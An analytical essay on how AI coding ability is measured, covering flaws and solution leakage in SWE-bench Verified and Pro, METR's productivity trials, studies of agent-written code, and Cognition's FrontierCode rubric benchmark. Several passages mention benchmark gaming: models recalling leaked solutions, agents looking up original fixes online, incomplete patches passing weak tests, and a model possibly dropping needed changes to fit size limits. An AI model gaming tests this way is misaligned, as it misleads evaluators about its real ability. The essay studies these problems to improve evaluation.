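OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for different reasons. It had created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older set, SWE-bench, and keeping 500 that seemed fair. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

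Some tests were too narrow and required details that weren't in the issue. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the original developer invented, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. Other tests were too wide. The sympy issue about the missing zero describes one of three faults that the original pull request fixed, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the fault described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

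The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't examine the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI's models had nevertheless begun to solve problems that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the issue didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which it had apparently learned from its training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce exact details of some problems or their solutions, and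 Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID.

Tests that fail correct patches make scores too low and leaked solutions make them too high, but neither explains why maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests. If anything, leaks should have narrowed METR's gap, because a patch recalled from memory would resemble one the project had already merged. New problems with flawless tests would fix both of the problems OpenAI raised, but the patch with the 40 copied lines would still pass. To catch it, someone has to read the code or write a rubric of what a reader would look for, like the one used in the later benchmark FrontierCode.

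The two investigations conflict on one point. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, whereas OpenAI found many tests that fail correct patches. METR checked its assumption on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found acceptable patches for only one issue, or 3.7%. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of failed patches, METR's gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also have other faults that a maintainer would object to.

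When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Software agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

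Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these probably have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models may also have guessed what unfair tests required, or learned it in training, though OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of leaked solutions than in SWE-bench Verified.

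OpenAI attributes the problems with both benchmarks to their reuse of existing issues and tests. Developers wrote these for one another, often after long discussion, and a test written to check one fix doesn't reliably check others. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it reports its own runs, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### What happens to code after merging

A maintainer's acceptance is also a proxy. When maintainers ask for a change, they are predicting that the code would otherwise make more work for the project later, and they may be wrong. They may insist on conventions that never matter, or approve a patch with a hidden bug. Several studies in 2026 examined what happens to agents' code after a project merges it.

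Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They estimated how likely a line was to be changed or deleted at any moment after merging, and compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project. They found no clear overall difference. The ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), where 1 would mean no difference. But within 180 days, people and agents had changed 4.0% of agents' lines to fix bugs, compared with 2.7% of human lines.

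Xia and Miller also found some support for careful review. Agents' code needed relatively more changes in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each 10-percentage-point increase in unreviewed merging was associated with an increase of about 6% in this burden. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, and projects that skip reviews probably differ in other ways.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found large differences between agents in how often there were signs that someone had reversed the changes. The rate of apparent reversals was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, an agent made to carry out whole tasks by itself. Relative to the size of the change, none of the five agents' pull requests led to more follow-up work than people's did. Both measures are crude, because Kraishan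 identified reversals from the wording of later commits (saved sets of changes) and counted follow-up work only in the file that the pull request had changed most. People also choose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex may have had easier ones.

Other researchers disagree even about whether agents' code outlasts human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, suspected that the disagreement was partly due to the methods used. They took 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 projects and analyzed the same lines in 88 ways, varying, for example, what counts as a change and whether to compare code across projects or only within them.

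Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in almost every analysis. The result for Devin depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 comparisons found this, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Treating lines as independent can greatly overstate the evidence, because a developer's single decision to reformat a 5,000-line file counts as 5,000 separate events.

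Small choices about data can matter as much. In the same pull requests, 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines were in folders for third-party or automatically generated code, which developers replace wholesale. Including those lines raised the share of human lines that were later changed from 30.1% to 50.3%. In another check, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, matched "Co-authored-by", the note that agents add to their commits. This made agents' code seem to need far more preventive maintenance than it did.

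Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five earlier studies to their own data, and could change each study's result by altering a single choice. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference between agents' and human code within projects. But the higher rate of bug fixing depended on how they identified bug-fixing commits. Xia and Miller had checked their labels against 100 commits that one of them labeled by hand, and the two sets agreed almost perfectly, so their result may still hold for their projects.

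Even with better methods, these studies couldn't show whether METR's maintainers were right, because they all follow only code that somebody had already accepted. If agents' merged code holds up well, that may be because maintainers rejected the rest. How long a line of code survives is also an unclear sign of its quality, since people leave a line alone both when it works and when nobody uses the feature it belongs to.

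Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, avoided the selection problem by running an experiment. They deleted the bodies of some functions from a project and had an agent write new ones. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests, so the agent's code and the original human code were equivalent on those tests. An agent then tried to resolve a further issue, starting from either the agent's version or the human one.

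Across four models and four benchmarks, agents that started from an agent's code had a lower success rate in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better clues. The existing tests had missed these changes, though a careful reviewer might notice them.

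METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more code, and documentation or a familiar style could matter less if people rarely read the code. But Patel and colleagues' result suggests that some hidden faults slow agents down too. However, their experiment drew its follow-on issues from existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. If a model remembers the original fix from its training, that fix would fit the original human code best, which could account for part of the difference.

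## METR's productivity trial: developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's maintainers were judging code they could read. In an earlier METR trial, developers instead estimated how much time AI had saved them. They thought it had cut their working time by about 20%, but they had actually taken longer with it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to trust practitioners' impressions before a measurement exists.

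### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

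Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, splitting up anything that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI for that task. When it was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

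Earlier field studies had mostly counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which AI can increase even when developers don't get more done. METR's developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so they couldn't improve their results by splitting one task into three.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

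The simple averages show an even larger slowdown, of 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts, using the model

ln *T* = α + β*A* + δ ln *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the unexplained remainder. A value of β means that AI changed the time by *e*^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

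The correction works because the developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. However, they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed.

In an essay on how it announced the result, METR (2025) called the misjudgment a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes within two percentage points of zero but is far from the 20% time saving the developers believed they had achieved. METR also expected the misjudgment to hold in more settings than the slowdown would.

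### Why the impression could fail

A developer does each task only once, so someone who has just spent 71 minutes on a bug with AI never finds out that it would have taken 60 minutes by hand. They have to guess, and if the task took longer than expected, they can reasonably conclude that the bug was harder than it looked. METR could detect the slowdown because it compared averages over 246 tasks.

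The developers may also have misjudged their speed because working with AI felt easier. Screen recordings show that when they used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reading its output. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. An hour of this could easily feel shorter than 50 minutes of concentrated programming. The extra time was also scattered across the work. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

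This explanation is plausible but unproven. A third developer noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence that developers were trading speed for ease unclear. They also found that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study, and doubt that they did so only because they misjudged their speed. If Cursor made the work more pleasant, the developers could have had good reason to keep using it even though they were wrong about how much time it saved.

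Judging finished code is a different task from estimating one's own speed. A maintainer who objects to 40 copied lines can point to them, and a colleague can check, but the pull request doesn't show how much time AI saved. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the judgments of METR's maintainers, though they too were partly predicting how much work a patch would cause later. It is stronger evidence against a developer's claim that a new model has doubled their output. Developers who call a model better can mean that its code is cleaner or that they finish work sooner, and only the first can be checked by reading the code.

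### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and they may have been unusual. Developers who rely heavily on AI might have declined to join a trial that made them give it up for half their tasks. Becker and colleagues heard no such objection while recruiting, but couldn't rule out the problem. The slowdown was similar under several methods of calculation, although one gave somewhat wider margins of error.

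Critics also pointed out that these developers knew their projects so well that they hardly needed help. Becker and colleagues largely agree. The developers were slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and one developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where an edit belongs. The result is compatible with AI saving a lot of time for someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code. It is also specific to the tools of early 2025. The developers mostly used then-leading models, but they finished most of the tasks in February and March, before Claude Opus 4 was released.

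Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one apparent exception was a developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him reduces the apparent benefit of long experience to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would help.

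Extra work doesn't seem to explain why the developers took longer with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use it, but this difference could be chance (*p* = 0.16), and the extra lines may have added nothing. Developers who said that AI had made their tasks grow were also slowed down less than the others, whereas extra work should have slowed them down more. Faulty timekeeping doesn't seem to explain the slowdown either. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the developers' reports and 25% based on the recordings.

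Before the trial, models' scores on coding benchmarks, experts' forecasts and the developers' experience all suggested that AI would save time. None of these was based on timing this kind of work, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

### METR's follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The data covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

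For the returning developers, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is a little over twice its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. But the 10 who returned may have been slowed down less in the first trial than the original 16 as a whole.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for three but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 15% of her time overall, but if she keeps those three tasks out of the study, METR will measure no saving.

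For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. One weakness of this argument is that it relies on developers' expectations about AI, which the first trial showed to be wrong on average. But developers may still know which tasks AI helps with most, just as they knew which tasks would take a long time. And a developer who expects AI to cut a 20-hour task to 2 hours would have to be very wrong for it to save no time at all.

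Other problems had less to do with what developers expected. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding up these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what they said in conversation. It calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The remedies it is considering include shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and trials in which each person uses AI for all tasks or none. The second design would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to join.

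METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording (METR, 2026). Both answers could be honest. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but she would never have built it without AI because her project barely needs it. Her tenfold speed-up on that task is a poor measure of how much more useful work she does.

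Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents with the most extreme answers, who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the respondents may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

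### Pull requests at one company

Companies usually can't assign AI use at random, but they can count what their developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure of productivity was merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

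The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. This includes a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI and a larger gain from accumulated use. The larger gain is less certain, because developers who write more code also accumulate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.

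The company had made pull requests a target, so Goodhart's law is a worry. But the developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Output also rose mainly after each developer adopted AI and changed little at the time of the announcement. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and his colleagues regard this as evidence that developers weren't gaming the count, but don't claim it shows what the extra code was worth. For instance, pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and the data can't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

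The count also leaves out review work. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But they may not reverse changes with the kinds of faults that led METR's maintainers to reject patches.

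The company was also a favorable case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large projects that were about ten years old on average.

### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations had a much smaller estimated effect at the later stages of production.

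| What is counted | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that people can install, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage and equal weights,

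output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. If AI raises *C* to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

A developer who correctly feels that writing code has become several times faster could therefore still be wrong to expect several times as much finished software. This can't explain the error in METR's first trial, where developers estimated the time for whole tasks, but it may explain some of the threefold gains in METR's survey.

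Releases are a better measure of finished work than commits, but a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single correction. The 30% could therefore understate the gain if developers now put more into each release. It could also overstate the gain if people tend to adopt an AI tool just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

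They also looked at whether anyone used the additional software. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have discovered them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The data also don't cover software that companies build for their own use, like the researcher's chart, where saving time could be valuable even if nothing is released publicly.

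## FrontierCode: maintainers' judgment written down as a rubric

Counting pull requests and releases doesn't show whether the code in them is good. METR's maintainers could judge that by reading the code, but they read 296 patches from five older models, and someone would have to recruit them again to evaluate a new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to make such judgments reusable. For its benchmark FrontierCode, maintainers wrote down in advance what they would check before merging a change, and software applies their criteria to any model's patch.

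*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version of the benchmark on June 8. More than 20 maintainers built its 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects that they look after. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total.

Most earlier coding benchmarks took far less labor per task. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its tasks came from searching projects' histories for changes with suitable tests, and that engineers then wrote up the problem and a list of requirements. FrontierCode's maintainers picked their tasks by hand. Some combine several pull requests, and others began as an informal request. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, because the model is supposed to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines, as a human contributor would.

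### From a maintainer's objections to a score

The rubrics cover six qualities, and the software has a different way of checking most of them.

| Question about the patch | How the software checks it |
|---|---|
| Does it solve the problem? | Runs tests that the model hasn't seen |
| Does it break anything else? | Runs a command and looks for errors |
| Does it meet the project's build and formatting rules? | Runs a command and looks for errors |
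| Do the model's own tests capture the new behavior? | Runs them on the unfixed code, where they should fail |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits |
| Is the code readable, well designed and in keeping with the project's conventions? | Has an LLM judge grade it against written instructions |

The maintainer makes each item on the rubric either a blocker, which would stop a merge, or a non-blocker, such as a point of style. Correctness is always a blocker, but performance or an oversized patch can be one too. If *cᵢ* is 1 when the patch meets item *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the item's weight, then

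score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker, and otherwise Σ*wᵢcᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

A rubric might give 60 points to blockers, 25 to readability and 15 to precise data types. A readable patch that meets every blocker but has loose types would score 85%. A patch that fails one blocker would score 0, even if it were otherwise perfect. Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem. If the five runs score 100, 85, 85, 0 and 0, the model gets their average, 54%, for that task. Cognition publishes the result for the effort with the best average.

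In practice, a patch's score depends almost entirely on whether it passes the blockers. In a post on X on June 30, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 passed the blockers 57.6% of the time on the full set of tasks and scored 53.8%. Failed attempts count as zero, so if both figures come from the same setting, the passing attempts averaged about 93% (53.8/57.6). They lost only about 7% of their marks on the finer points, so a maintainer's taste has much effect on the score only where the maintainer has made it a blocker.

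### Checks on tests, scope and alternative solutions

A model can easily write a test that doesn't check whether its fix works. For the sympy function that left out zero, it could write a test that checks only whether the function returns a list, which would pass before and after the fix. FrontierCode catches this by running the model's tests on the original code, where they have to fail. METR had asked its maintainers to overlook missing tests, so its study didn't assess this part of a contributor's job. But FrontierCode's check can miss useless tests when a task calls for a new function, because any test that uses the function will fail on the original code, where it doesn't exist yet.

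The scope limits are meant to catch assistants that rewrite half a file when the user wanted a one-line change. A maintainer can list the files a patch may touch and cap the number of changed lines. An LLM can also check whether the changes stay inside, say, a single function.

The third unusual check handles valid solutions that differ from the original developer's. In SWE-bench Verified, a correct patch for pylint failed if it didn't use the name get_annotation. SWE-bench Pro's requirements can include such names, which is fair to the model but leaves it fewer design choices. Cognition instead built mutagent, a tool that uses an LLM to edit the tests, or sometimes the program, to fit the names and wording in the patch before the tests run as usual. Task descriptions can therefore be short, but an LLM that changes a test's expected result along with a function's name could hide a real fault.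 Lu and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

### Two patches that print the same warning

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The model has to write a function called LOG_WARNING() that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, a program's usual channel for messages about problems. It then has to use this function for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines, and there are two obvious ways to handle them. In simplified form:

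```cpp
// Version 1
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is out of date.\n"
              << "Run the upgrade first.\n";

// Version 2
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is out of date.\n";
std::cerr << "Run the upgrade first.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote Version 2. In C++, std::cerr writes to standard error, and so does LOG_WARNING(), so users see the same two lines with either version, and no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But Version 2 fails a blocker and scores 0 because it relies on LOG_WARNING() and std::cerr always writing to the same place. If someone later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a log file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen.

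The criterion seems reasonable, since the description did call for the function in every warning and the later lines are part of the warning. The zero is harder to defend, because a patch that doesn't compile gets the same score. A maintainer who received Version 2 would probably leave a comment, and the contributor could fix it in a minute. FrontierCode, like METR's study, gives the model no chance to respond to feedback, so its scores are more relevant to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a task than to someone who expects to go back and forth with it.

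Still, this criterion comes with a written reason that anyone can dispute, unlike the vague unease of OpenAI's testers. A maintainer who thinks Version 2 is fine can argue that nobody will ever redirect the warnings, and a colleague can respond.

### How authors attacked their own rubrics

Lu and colleagues found rubrics harder to check than tests, which only have to separate right from wrong, so a test's author can look at one solution at a time. A rubric should also give the better of two working patches the higher score, so its author has to compare solutions.

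The author of a task first justifies every rubric item in writing. Then they act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and look for a wrong or incomplete solution that still passes. Cognition has Devin look for such solutions too. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, they write four solutions of different quality, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, to see whether the rubric gives them different scores. An experienced colleague reviews the result, followed by a Cognition researcher, and most tasks go back for changes more than once. For a random subset, researchers solve the task themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

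These steps address faults that undermined earlier benchmarks. An author who wrote an alternative fix for pylint would almost certainly have noticed that the tests required one particular name. Trying to cheat should expose tests that check too little, a fault OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Pro.

It is less clear that the process would expose a maintainer's eccentric preferences. The same person writes the rubric and the four solutions and decides what each solution deserves, so a good spread mostly shows that the author is consistent. Another maintainer of the same project might rank the four differently, just as METR's maintainers rejected some human patches that their projects had already merged.

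An outside audit would be more convincing. To audit SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave software agents each project's code so they could run the tests and study failed attempts. It also trained experienced engineers to look for the same kinds of fault. It could do this because the tasks were public. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent models from learning them in training, so outsiders can't inspect the rubrics without its help.

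### Scores on three versions

FrontierCode 1.0 had three nested sets: Extended (all 150 tasks), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, scored 37% on Extended, 16% on Main and 3.8% on Diamond.

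Because the sets overlap, one can estimate scores on the easiest 50 tasks. Opus averaged 51.8% over all 150 tasks, for a total of 7,770 points, of which 3,430 came from the hardest 100. The remaining 4,340 points give an average of about 87% on the easiest 50. The same calculation gives Kimi about 79%. Both figures are approximate because the best reasoning effort may differ between sets. The much-quoted 13.4% describes only the hardest third of the benchmark. If Cognition chose that third by looking at where models failed, that choice partly explains the low scores.

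Cognition published no margins of error with these results. If attempts mostly score either nothing or close to full marks, the standard error for 13.4% on 50 tasks is between 2 and 5 points, and is higher the more the model fails the same tasks on every run. GPT-5.5's 6.3% is uncertain too, so Opus's 7-point lead is only tentative evidence that it is better. Publishing only each model's score at its best reasoning effort adds a small bias. If a model had five equally good settings, picking the highest score could add up to about 2.5 points through luck, and a model with fewer settings would gain less.

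The original fixes are often on the internet, where an agent can look them up. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 still allows legitimate use of the internet but now gives a run zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution. Version 1.1 also dropped the Diamond set. Cognition had warned in its June 30 post that coming adjustments might slightly change the rankings.

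Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) describes a larger revision. The company wanted to test for the faults that force people to step in when they use Devin, such as misreading what the user wants or overlooking the long-term effects of a change. As a contrast, it cites a task from another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task's instructions spell out nearly everything, including the exact speed-up that the hidden grader requires.

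Version 2.0 draws on 55% more projects and adds security fixes and performance improvements. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1. It also has 43% more blockers, with more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of the program and a neighboring part has the same bug, the model should find and fix both.

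Models' scores fell by very different amounts.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
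| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, so version 2.0 makes them easier to tell apart. The extra blockers may explain part of this. If one model meets each blocker 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, and each model's successes are independent, they pass a task with seven blockers 70% and 48% of the time. With ten blockers, or 43% more, they pass 60% and 35% of the time. Both models score much lower and the gap between them widens, although neither has become worse at meeting a given requirement. The all-or-nothing rule also turns a 5-point difference on each requirement into a difference of more than 20 points in the score.

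The emphasis on thoroughness can conflict with the limits on scope. If an agent also fixes the same bug in a neighboring file, one maintainer might value the thoroughness, while another might want that fix in a separate pull request. The model has to infer the maintainer's preference from the description and the code. Human contributors have to guess too, but they can ask the maintainer.

### The 81% claim

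Near the top of their announcement, Lu and colleagues claim "an 81% lower false positive rate compared to SWE-Bench Pro". Further down, they claim 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". These claims differ because misclassifications include both false positives (wrong solutions that the grader accepts) and false negatives (correct solutions that the grader rejects).

Suppose a benchmark wrongly accepts 10 solutions out of 100 (false positives) and wrongly rejects 20 (false negatives), for a total of 30 errors. Cutting the false positives by 81% leaves about 2, plus all 20 false negatives, so total errors fall by only 27%. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 6. For SWE-bench Pro, the claims that false positives fell by 81% and that all errors fell by 81% can both be true only if false negatives also fell by 81%.

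OpenAI found many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so it is also an easy benchmark to improve on. Another benchmark could have far fewer errors and still contain a fair number.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Engineers can usually agree on whether a patch fixes a bug, but they may disagree about whether the grader was right to fail Version 2 of the warning patch, because that depends on whether they accept the maintainer's criterion. If Cognition used the maintainers' criteria to decide which solutions were correct, a grader built from the same criteria would make few errors almost by definition. Lu and colleagues say the 81% comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, but they don't say how many attempts they examined or who decided which were correct.

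They also say that FrontierCode gives "the most accurate ranking currently available". Even very accurate grading of individual patches wouldn't establish this, because a ranking also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. On version 1.1, Opus 5.5 led Astra by 1.3 points, which is too little to show which model is better.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark. It sells Devin, an agent that runs other companies' models, and it published Sonnet 5's score alongside the news that customers could now use that model in Devin. There is no sign that Cognition designed the benchmark to favor its own products. SWE-2, apparently its own model, fell from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

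### Whether higher scores mean better code

Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main in June, and by October Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1. These scores don't show how much Anthropic's models improved, because the rules changed in between and Cognition didn't label the set of tasks in its comparison of versions 1.1 and 2.0. The difference is 20 points if the 54.6% is for Main, which Epoch AI uses for its own chart, but less than 3 if it is for Extended, where Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%.

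Even a large improvement could reflect a better fit to the rubric. Keeping the tasks private makes such fitting harder but doesn't rule it out. Whenever Cognition tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the task description and parts of the code, as happens in Chatbot Arena, though not the rubric. Cognition has also offered to evaluate any developer's models, so a company could try several versions and release the one that scores best.

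Developers can also train models for the habits that FrontierCode is known to reward, such as writing small patches and tests that fail on the old code. I think much of this would be welcome, since most maintainers like those habits too. But Goodhart's law would apply if, for instance, a model learned to leave out a necessary change to stay within the size limit.

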